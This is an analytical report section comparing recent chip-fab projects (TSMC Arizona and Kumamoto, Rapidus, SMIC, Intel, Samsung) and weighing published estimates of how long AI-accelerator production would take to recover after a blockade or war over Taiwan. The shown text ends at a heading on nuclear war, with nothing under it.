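TSMC announced its Arizona fab in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion and production due in early 2024. Construction began in April 2021. The first engineers hired for the plant arrived in Taiwan for training that month, according to *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021). Hundreds more followed, many staying for a year or longer.

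TSMC began installing machines in December 2022. In July 2023 it said it could not find enough workers with the skills to install them, postponed production to 2025 and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC started volume production in late 2024, ahead of the new date and about three and a half years after construction began. By August 2024 the site had around 2,200 employees, and The New York Times reported that roughly half had come from Taiwan. TSMC also brought Taiwanese builders, who made up three of the five main construction partners that Patel and colleagues count.

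Yield in Arizona was good from the start. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's Arizona business said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan, while TSMC describes the yields as comparable. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had already been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so it had fixed most of the problems before it moved the process. They add that Arizona began mainly with small chips of around 1 square centimetre, while fabs in Taiwan were making Nvidia processors of nearly 8 square centimetres.

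Size matters because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones. (Real yields on large chips are usually better than this, because defects cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.) Arizona has since moved on to harder products. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell accelerators made there.

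In Arizona, TSMC seems to have avoided most of the yield loss that Hatch and Mowery found when companies moved a process between plants. TSMC moved both its recipes and its people there, so it is unclear which of the two was responsible. Nobody has tried to start a leading-edge fab with TSMC's recipes and none of its staff.

In late 2026, TSMC's first Arizona fab was still making 4 nm-class chips, while its fabs in Taiwan had moved on to 3 nm and then 2 nm. TSMC finished the second Arizona building in 2025 and plans volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Machines were due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The first fab took about two years to go from its first machine to volume production. The second is supposed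 to take about one, which would be a large gain from local experience if TSMC manages it.

The delay to TSMC's 3 nm production in Arizona was not entirely technical. In 2022 the company planned to start in 2026, and it later postponed the start to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date forward to 2027 because American customers wanted their chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

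The budget has grown to $265 billion, according to TSMC, mostly because the plan now covers many more fabs. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce counted 12 planned fabs and packaging plants in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, the site has over 3,500 staff, and TSMC intends to put about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and later processes in Arizona.

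##### What still comes from Asia

Arizona's plants cannot yet make a finished accelerator. TSMC began early construction work on its first packaging plant there only in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that packaging should start by 2028. Until then, accelerator dies made in Arizona will depend mainly on packaging in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

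Materials are another weak point. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no plants in Arizona, so the fab relied on shipments and engineering support from Asia. A TSMC executive told a conference in 2025 that in Taiwan the company can get anything it needs within an hour.

Local supply can also fail. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it buys this service from the industrial gas company Linde. In 2025 an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The Arizona business's profit fell to $1.4 million in the quarter of the outage, from $140 million the quarter before.

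#### Kumamoto

TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, which the 2026 earthquake stopped for six days, took about two years and eight months to go from the start of construction to volume production, almost a year less than the Arizona plant. Crews started construction in April 2022 and worked day and night, and volume production began around the end of 2024, as planned.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Arizona because the Kumamoto plant makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips, using processes that TSMC had already run for about a decade. The region also already had chip plants, suppliers and experienced workers. Sony, one of TSMC's partners in the plant, lent about 200 people. The planned staff was 1,700, including about 320 from TSMC. That is a much smaller share than in Arizona, which suggests that a new fab needs fewer experts from abroad when local people already have chipmaking experience.

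### Rapidus

Rapidus was founded in August 2022, with backing from eight Japanese companies including Toyota and Sony, to make 2 nm chips in 2027. No Japanese company had made logic chips more advanced than about 40 nm. Rapidus licensed IBM's 2 nm process and sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York. Japan's government has given Rapidus 2.6 trillion yen (about $17 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

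Rapidus made a quick start. It began construction in Hokkaido in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024, and started up the pilot line in April 2025. In July 2025 it announced its first working transistors.

Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM, the small, fast memory inside every processor. The company had needed stable SRAM production by that summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least several months late. People familiar with the project also described trouble keeping dust out of the cleanroom. Some thought Rapidus might eventually succeed, after years of delay. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, likewise describes memory cells as a much harder problem than single transistors.

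A single working transistor does not prove that a process can make an advanced processor. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors that must match closely, and an advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of these cells. If one cell in a million were faulty, a chip with 200 million cells would have 200 bad ones. Designers include spare cells to replace some of them, but the process still has to produce nearly identical transistors across the whole chip.

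Rapidus said it still planned to start production between October 2027 and March 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). In early December it limited that start to standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, and postponed chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). An executive attributed the delay to growing demands from customers, which have slowed work on the design kit, a set of files describing the transistors' behaviour for chip designers. That may be true, but the kit also can't be finished while the transistors keep changing.

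The AI chips will therefore arrive at least five and a half years after Rapidus began. IBM could teach Rapidus how to build a 2 nm transistor but not how to make billions of them every day, because it designed the process in a research laboratory and has not run a volume fab since it gave its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015. TSMC's engineers in Arizona, by contrast, already had experience with equivalent volume production in Taiwan.

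As of July 2026, Rapidus also had no customer committed to buying its chips in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). This problem would disappear after the loss of Taiwan.

### China

China's chipmakers have plenty of money, engineers and customers, but export controls limit what equipment they can buy. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and American rules restrict other advanced tools. But China could still buy many DUV machines, and it stocked up on foreign equipment before each new restriction, so its experience doesn't show what a country could do without foreign suppliers.

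#### SMIC without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was shipping 7 nm chips by 2021, less than two years after starting 14 nm production. It owed much of this to Liang Mong Song, a former TSMC research director who had also worked for Samsung before joining SMIC in 2017. In a resignation letter leaked in 2020, Liang wrote that he and his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, which would take most companies more than ten. He was complaining about his treatment at the time, and developing a process is easier than running it at high yield, but SMIC still progressed quickly. It also had TSMC's work to follow. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2, is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7.

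Progress then slowed. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took one of these chips apart and found that N+3 has about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6, which went into production in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC took only two years to get from 7 nm to 5 nm.

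SMIC makes up for the lack of EUV by using many extra steps to make each fine layer. It uses quadruple patterning for the tightest layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. The fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines made of film. It then repeats the process to double the number again. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, any of which can ruin the chip.

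*Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, March 2026) concluded that yields on N+3 would be too low for data-centre chips, which are much larger than phone chips. By the yield formula, at 0.5 defects per square centimetre (a number chosen only for illustration), 61% of 1 cm² phone chips would work but only 2% of 8 cm² accelerator dies.

#### Accelerators and memory

Huawei's accelerators have mostly used SMIC's older N+2 process. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on these chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%. In June, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

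Some of that output uses dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC through other companies. A 910C contains two dies, so this stock alone could supply up to a million accelerators.

Manufacturing capacity is now the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that the shortage of 7 nm-class wafers from SMIC holds these chips back more than their design does. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, reports that SMIC announced record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and gave AI as one reason, but the AI-related products it listed were power-management, memory and controller chips. These are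 not accelerators, and most do not need an advanced process.

Memory may be just as scarce. Huawei built up a large stock of South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, well under half of Huawei's plan. CXMT is improving. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the company announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026. However, the first products are for phones and laptops and are not HBM.

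In the same month, Huawei brought forward one of its next accelerators, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. That date is when the design should be ready, and it doesn't indicate how many of the chips SMIC can make.

#### The EUV prototype

*Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December it had not yet made a working chip.

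Like Collins's laser builders, the project's team relied on people who already knew the machine. Former ASML engineers were critical, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reported that they worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. Recruits received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars. About a hundred recent graduates also worked on the project, taking lithography machines apart and putting them back together.

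Beijing wants the machine to make chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to Asia Times. The government's wider push for chip self-sufficiency had been under way for about six years at the time of Reuters' report. Counting from the start of that push, reaching production in 2030 would take about 11 years, roughly half as long as the original 21-year effort. The Chinese team hopes to get from the first prototype to production in three to five years, compared with about 17 for the first developers.

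Copying a working machine has probably saved years, but the hardest part may still be ahead. Sources told Reuters that the main obstacle was matching the precision of Zeiss's optics, and the project's best-known recruits came from ASML, which buys its mirrors from Zeiss. The dates also come from people inside a secret government programme, who have reason to be optimistic. If the 2030 date slips by five years, the second attempt will have saved much less time.

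### Intel and Samsung

Intel had trouble similar to SMIC's after 7 nm without facing export controls, which suggests that controls alone don't explain SMIC's slow progress. Intel planned to introduce its 10 nm process in about 2015 but did not sell the chips in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, and because EUV was not ready, it relied on the same kind of repeated patterning that SMIC uses now. Its chief executive later admitted that the target had been too aggressive. Intel had these problems even though it was then the world's most successful chipmaker, spent about $13 billion a year on research, and still employed the engineers who had developed the previous generation.

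Samsung began making 3 nm chips in June 2022, half a year before TSMC, using a new type of transistor, but yields were low and it attracted few large customers. It also had trouble with memory, although it had made memory chips for four decades and could study its competitors' products. It announced its 12-layer HBM3E memory in February 2024 but did not pass Nvidia's tests until about September 2025.

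Both companies later recovered some of the lost ground with their 2 nm chips and Samsung's high-bandwidth memory. Still, experienced people at both, with every tool they wanted, lost one to four years to problems in a single product. A recovery plan that allows two years for building and no time for fixing a persistent fault is therefore too optimistic.

TrendForce noted that TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all missed the original dates for their US fabs. Intel has delayed its Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, and Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, due in 2024, slipped by at least two years. Intel was losing money, and Samsung had too few orders to justify equipping the fab. Stratechery argues that orders are scarce because the chip is a small part of a system's cost, so a designer who leaves TSMC saves little and could ruin a whole product. If TSMC stopped producing, these designers would compete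 for capacity in Ohio and Texas.

### Quick cases and slow ones

| Project | Source of the know-how | Construction began | Volume production | Original target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Own staff, old process | April 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | Own staff, process over two years old | April 2021 | Late 2024 | Early 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | Own staff, process nearly five years old | 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 2026 |
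| Rapidus, standard chips | Process licensed from a laboratory | September 2023 | October 2027 to March 2028 (planned) | 2027 |
| Rapidus, AI chips | Process licensed from a laboratory | September 2023 | April 2028 or later (planned) | 2027 |

The fastest projects copied a process that was already working in another fab, with people from that fab there to help. Rapidus, Intel and Samsung were all trying to make something that no one had yet made in volume. By that standard, SMIC's work on its first 7 nm chips belongs with the fast projects, because TSMC had already shown what to aim for and several of SMIC's leaders had worked at TSMC.

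Money mattered less than one might expect. Rapidus got its building and EUV machines on time but still could not make memory cells. China has probably spent more than anyone else.

After a regional loss, the outcome would depend heavily on which process the rebuilders chose. If enough of the old staff were available, they might have 16 nm chips in under three years and 4 nm chips in three to four. Going straight to the newest process might take six years or more and could fail. Older processes produce slower chips, so they are better suited to the running test than to the growth test.

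Even a timeline of three to four years depends on help that a disaster might remove. TSMC's engineers in Arizona could call a working fab in Taiwan, compare measurements, and ask for another hundred technicians. TSMC was also opening only a few fabs abroad at a time. Patel and colleagues point out that only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers can start up a foreign fab. They count about 83,000 TSMC employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, which leaves about 11,000 elsewhere. If each new fab needed 1,100 experienced people, as Arizona did in 2024, the entire overseas staff could start about ten, but only by leaving the fabs they already run.

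Every builder also bought from a working world economy. ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron supplied Arizona. Rapidus uses Dutch lithography machines and an American process. Even the secret laboratory in Shenzhen took parts from old ASML machines, and SMIC's fabs contain a lot of foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues write that restoring advanced logic production "from zero would take decades". They don't show how they arrived at that estimate, and no project so far can test it because none has started from anywhere near zero.

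## Estimates of what losing Taiwan would cost in time

The builders in Arizona, Kumamoto and Hokkaido could all rely on a normally working chip industry, with TSMC's Taiwanese fabs at its centre. Several groups have estimated how long recovery would take if those fabs stopped. Their estimates range from about 90 days to decades, because they time different things and make different assumptions about Taiwan's engineers and neighbours.

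### Published recovery times

In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's contract fabs would take at least three years and $350 billion. BCG's summary of the study, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, put 92% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea.

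The cost estimate now looks too low. TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from its more expensive processes (7 nm and below), according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Its Arizona site alone, which will hold only part of its capacity, has a budget of $265 billion. Three years may also be too short, since TSMC took three and a half years to open its first Arizona fab, even with support from its operations in Taiwan.

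*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites a shorter estimate from a report, which said other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post does not explain the method, but "catch up" suggests that the report estimated how soon a rival could make a chip as good as TSMC's. That wait may already be close to zero, because Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market before TSMC did. However, they still make far fewer leading-edge chips for outside customers than TSMC does.

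The same post quotes a much gloomier prediction from 2022, that the loss of Taiwan's chip industry would hold world output at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Taiwan makes about 20% of the world's semiconductors, according to Vision of Humanity, so losing it could not by itself take output back two decades. The prediction also depends on the claim that Samsung and Intel need Taiwanese inputs and would have to stop production without them. Some of their production might well stop for a while, but the prediction came without a calculation, and it is hard to see why replacing those inputs would take 15 years.

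Other estimates are vaguer. The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute's *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023) sorts disruptions by length, with most natural disasters and accidents lasting up to 30 days, a blockade 4 to 10 months, and a war a year or more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that production would take several years to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thought that fabs left idle by a blockade could need months to restart exports. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, said that a fab cannot restart for 90 days after a blackout (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

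| Estimate | Date | What it times | Method and main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days (Gelsinger, in Focus Taiwan) | 2026 | Restarting a fab after a blackout | Remark in an interview; fab undamaged |
| Months (Bloomberg Economics) | 2026 | Restarting exports after a blockade | Scenario; fabs intact but idle |
| 4 to 10 months (US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute) | 2023 | Length of a disruption such as a blockade | Judgement based on past events |
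| 20 months (quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*) | Not given | Rivals catching up with TSMC | Not explained |
| At least 3 years (BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association) | 2021 | Replacing Taiwan's contract fabs | Investment estimate; other countries can build |
| Perhaps 15 years (quoted in the same forum post) | 2022 | Regaining fabs, tools and know-how | No calculation; Taiwan's engineers unavailable |
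| Decades (Patel and colleagues) | 2025 | Restoring advanced logic "from zero" | Not explained |

The estimates of 20 months and 15 years do not really conflict, because they cover jobs of different sizes. Even if Intel matched TSMC's best process tomorrow, reducing the catching-up time to zero, the world would still lack most of its leading-edge fabs, which would take years to build. Replacing Taiwan's chemical makers, packaging plants and parts suppliers as well would take even longer. BCG's cost estimates also rise with the size of the job, from $350 billion for replacing Taiwan's fabs to at least $1 trillion for giving every region its own complete supply chain.

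The estimates also assume different workforces. A three-year rebuild needs experienced engineers from the start, while those who predicted 15 years expected most of Taiwan's engineers to be lost and their replacements to take a generation to train. BCG's estimate also relies on "the rest of the world" being able to build. A war in East Asia could prevent that by disrupting production in South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japan, which makes most photoresist and many of the chipmaking machines.

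### What the economic models measure

Economists have studied the cost of losing Taiwan much more than the recovery time. Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed model in February 2026. Its economists first removed Taiwan's share of chip supply, which they put at 62% of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. They then assumed that a factory missing a chip cannot finish its product, so phone output would fall by about 60% and car output by about 30%. Finally, they used trade tables to trace the effects on other industries, such as lower metal sales to carmakers, and added losses from tariffs and falling markets.

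In this model, a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output. A war between the United States and China would cost 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, because China would also stop exporting chips and fighting would close ports across the region. South Korea would lose 23% of its output and Japan 14.7%. The war in this scenario stays in Asia and involves no nuclear weapons.

The Institute for Economics and Peace reached a similar figure for a full conflict, $10 trillion, but a much smaller one for a blockade. Its site, Vision of Humanity, puts the cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, in the first year. Yet Taiwan itself would lose nearly 40% of its output in the institute's blockade scenario, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's. Given these differences, both sets of blockade estimates seem best treated as rough guides.

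*The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle) described a third study, written by McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022, that had stayed confidential. It estimated that output would fall by 11% in the United States and 16% in China.

None of the three gives a useful figure for AI accelerators. Bloomberg's 62% is an average over all cutting-edge logic chips. Accelerators depend on Taiwan far more, since TSMC makes about 90% of the wafers they need and does most of the advanced packaging. Bloomberg's trade data are from 2022, before most of the AI building boom, and its industry estimates cover phones, PCs, cars and shipping. McKinsey's study is equally old, though McKinsey did note that Taiwan led in assembling AI chips.

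The models also cover only one year, so they can't be used to estimate when production would return. Money would probably not be the obstacle to restoring it, because BCG's $350 billion is about 3% of the loss Bloomberg estimates for one year of war. Even three times BCG's figure would be worth spending to shorten the shortage by a few months.

### A blockade with the fabs intact

In a blockade, Taiwan could keep its buildings, machines and staff but lose its imports of fuel and materials. Fuel would run short first. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and makes roughly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Its gas stocks last 11 days, and the government plans to raise that to 14 from 2027. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts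 the crude oil reserve at 140 days, but this would be little help to the fabs because Taiwan makes very little electricity from oil.

In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with different amounts of force on each side. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Without new deliveries, natural gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about 20 weeks. The games were about ships, escalation and whether Taiwan could hold out, so they produced no estimate of how long chip production would take to recover.

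Fabs might keep running after the gas ran out. When power was short, Taiwanese authorities have usually protected strategic industries and let the shortages fall on households and other manufacturers, according to Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026). If, for illustration, fabs normally took a tenth of the island's electricity, they would need about a fifth of what remained without gas. The island might be able to supply that for some weeks, but not once the coal had run out too. Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages* reports that Oxford Economics sees disruption to chip production as inevitable if an energy shortage lasts.

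#### The argument over 90 days

On a visit to Taipei in November 2025, Gelsinger called energy Taiwan's greatest issue and said its supply was not resilient (Taipei Times, 2025). In July 2026, he said on a podcast that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's energy would do more economic damage than the Great Depression.

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs replied that the island had bought gas from many countries, through long-term contracts and on the spot market. It said the state power company had kept more than 10% of its generating capacity in reserve on 342 days in 2025, and that nearly all chip companies had kept operating after the large earthquakes of 1999 and 2024.

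The reply mostly misses Gelsinger's point, because spare power stations and a variety of fuel suppliers would not help if fuel ships could not reach Taiwan. The ministry does have a good recent example of coping with a smaller loss. About a third of Taiwan's LNG normally came from Qatar, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026). When the Iran war cut off that supply, Taiwan bought enough elsewhere to avoid any power shortage in the following months, but ships could still reach the island. The ministry's account of 1999 is also too positive, since power cuts shut the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, for six days.

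Gelsinger's 90 days is longer than any restart on record after a power cut alone. Most Hsinchu fabs were back to full output about two weeks after the 1999 earthquake, and Samsung's Austin fab took about six weeks after the Texas freeze. In December 2020, a one-hour power cut stopped a Taiwanese memory fab for several days, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute. But these outages were short, and engineers and parts could reach the fabs freely. After months without power, dozens of fabs would be restarting at the same time, with dirty cleanrooms, expired photoresist and no helium. Ninety days seems reasonable for that, and some fabs might need longer.

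Accelerators made from new wafers would ship months after the fabs restarted. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, and by Epoch AI's figures, turning a finished die into a shipped accelerator takes about another 16 weeks. If fabs needed between two weeks and three months to restart, the first of these accelerators would ship about seven to ten months after the blockade ended. Any undamaged dies already waiting for packaging could ship sooner.

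The length of the blockade adds to this time. Bloomberg's economists modelled a year-long blockade to keep their scenarios comparable, but expected a real one to end much sooner because of its cost and the risk of war.

### Fabs destroyed, engineers evacuated

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the quickest source of new accelerators would probably be TSMC's fab in Arizona, which already makes Nvidia dies. TSMC would have nowhere to package most of them until the fab's packaging plant opens, which is planned for 2028. Intel and Samsung have their own packaging lines, but Nvidia would have to adapt its products to them.

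Designers could also move to Intel's or Samsung's fabs. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that one company's logic chips cannot directly replace another's in a shortage. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that a company with a new source of chips also has to change its software and have its products recertified, both of which can be slow.

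A finished accelerator also needs many cheaper parts. Two of the three contractors that Nvidia names in its annual report, Hon Hai and Wistron, are Taiwanese. They have factories in other countries but buy many components in Taiwan. Older Taiwanese fabs make power-control and networking chips that data centres need.

Evacuated engineers would matter most in the later years, when companies were trying to open many fabs at once. About 72,000 of TSMC's 83,000 employees work in Taiwan. If a tenth of them escaped and had the right experience, they could start about six new fabs, assuming each needed 1,100 experienced staff, as TSMC's fabs in Arizona did. If half escaped, the main limit would be the supply of EUV machines rather than the number of engineers.

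Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider an organised evacuation of key engineers unlikely. Somebody would have to work out in advance which engineers were irreplaceable, and those engineers would have to be willing to return to the work when needed. Some would presumably refuse to leave their families. More likely, a few thousand people would leave on their own, either in the months of tension before a war or after it.

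### Fabs destroyed, engineers lost

Leading-edge chipmaking would survive even if nobody escaped from Taiwan, because TSMC would still have its staff abroad, and Intel and Samsung would have their own processes. Advanced packaging and TSMC's newest processes would suffer most, because nearly everyone who understands them is in Taiwan. A company rebuilding them would have good machines and some written knowledge but too few people who had done the job before, which is closer to Rapidus's position than to that of TSMC's Arizona plant.

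Chinese control of undamaged fabs could have much the same effect on customers elsewhere. The fabs would need foreign machines, parts and materials, and Vision of Humanity expects them to struggle under sanctions and with many of their engineers gone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes results from *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game in which players act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of recent games, the Chinese side invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's fabs, mainly because of competition for computing power. Western AI companies then fell back significantly, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. These results reflect what players and organisers believed about chips, so they are not independent evidence of how hard the restart would be.

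### How little slack there is

Surviving fabs could quickly replace some of Taiwan's output if they had spare capacity, and customers' stocks could cover some of the loss if they were large, but there is not much of either. *The GPU Tsunami* (Bajarin, 2026) reported that customers in July 2026 already wanted more leading-edge wafers than TSMC could make. The main exceptions to the lack of spare capacity are the plants that Intel and Samsung have been slow to finish for lack of orders. A half-finished building in Ohio or Texas could save a rebuilder a year or more, though it would still need machines.

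Peacetime spending has added capacity slowly. Mickle reported that the United States is on track to invest $200 billion in chip plants through 2030, which SEMI expects to increase American capacity by 50%. Because other countries are building too, the American share of world production would still be only about 10%.

McKinsey's 2022 study found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months before they ran out of chips, while Bloomberg's economists expected stocks to last only weeks. Stocks of accelerators are probably the smallest, since AI companies install them about as fast as they arrive.

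The memory shortage is an example of what happens when even one part is scarce. AI data centres use so much memory that phone and PC makers cannot get enough, although no disaster has damaged a memory fab. In February 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) forecast a 12.9% fall in smartphone shipments for the year and expected the shortage to last through 2026 and probably well into 2027. By August it had revised its forecast to a record 16.7% fall, with the average price rising 27.6% to $581 (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026).

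AI data centres and consumer devices compete for the same memory capacity. In February, IDC did not expect prices to return to their 2025 level within its forecast period, though it thought new memory plants might bring some relief.

Losing Taiwan would at first ease the memory shortage. Without TSMC's dies and packaging, South Korean memory makers would have few accelerators to supply, so they could switch some production lines from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) back to ordinary memory. Losing South Korea would worsen the shortage. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining memory, but a fab that makes ordinary memory cannot switch quickly to HBM, which requires extra steps to stack and connect the chips.

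### A range for each test of recovery

The table combines these estimates with the build times and delays of recent fab projects. Times are counted from the end of the blockade in the first row and from the destruction of the fabs in the other two. For the running test, the table gives the share of accelerators that would have failed before new ones arrived, using the earlier illustrative failure rate of 5% a year.

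| Path | Running test | Training test | Growth test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year blockade, fabs intact | About 9% fewer accelerators | 7 to 10 months | 1½ to 2 years |
| Fabs destroyed, many engineers evacuated | 10% to 19% fewer | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 8 years |
| Fabs destroyed, engineers lost | 14% to 26% fewer | 3 to 6 years | 7 to 15 years |

The running test is the easiest to pass in every row. A company that lost a fifth of its accelerators over four years would have to ration the rest or raise prices, but it could continue most of its services.

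The two-year estimate for the training test is based on TSMC finishing its Arizona packaging plant roughly on time and supplying it with dies made next door. The four-year estimate includes time to move designs to Intel or Samsung and improve the yield. If the engineers were lost, even the quickest recovery would probably take a year longer, because new people would have to learn the packaging. The upper estimate of six years is close to the five and a half years Rapidus expects to need for its AI chips.

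The growth test takes much longer to pass because the industry must do more than replace its lost output. Suppose the world's stock of accelerators had doubled from 50 to 100 in the last year before the war. If 5% fail each year, that took about 53 new ones. After three years without production, 86 would be left, and doubling that stock in a year would take about 90 new ones. The rebuilt industry would therefore need 1.7 times its old output, unless each new chip were much faster than the old ones.

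After a blockade, TSMC would have to expand by a similar factor. Packaging capacity has roughly doubled each year since 2023, so this might add about a year to the restart. For the case where the fabs are gone but many engineers have escaped, the lower estimate of four years is BCG's three-year minimum plus one year of expansion. The upper estimate is four years of construction plus four years of trouble like Intel's at 10 nm. Without the engineers, the estimates range from Rapidus's five and a half years plus time to expand, up to the 15 years predicted in 2022. Little evidence supports the 15-year figure, but it is a reasonable upper limit if ASML, Intel and Samsung are all still working.

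A war that closed South Korea's ports could change the estimate in every row, because it would cut off most of the world's HBM. Micron, the main supplier elsewhere, has several of its memory fabs in Taiwan. Fabs in Arizona could then be producing good processor dies within months and still have almost no memory to package with them.

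## Recovery of chip making after a global catastrophe

After the loss of Taiwan, chipmakers elsewhere could still buy machines from ASML, hire evacuated engineers and sell to rich customers. A global catastrophe might leave them unable to do any of this. Every country with machines, parts or chemicals to sell would have its own emergency and good reason to keep them. Governments would put their electricity, fuel and engineers into food first, then into restoring power and public order, and accelerators would be a low priority.

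No industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide and then recovered, so very little of what follows is based on measurement. Estimates of the damage come from models, and estimates of recovery time come from historical analogy and personal judgement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) says that the economic consequences of using nuclear weapons "remain underexplored". The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which considers wars of between one and 2,000 warheads, says that the social and economic effects of the resulting changes in ozone and sunlight are not well understood.

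### Three ways to lose industry

#### Nuclear war

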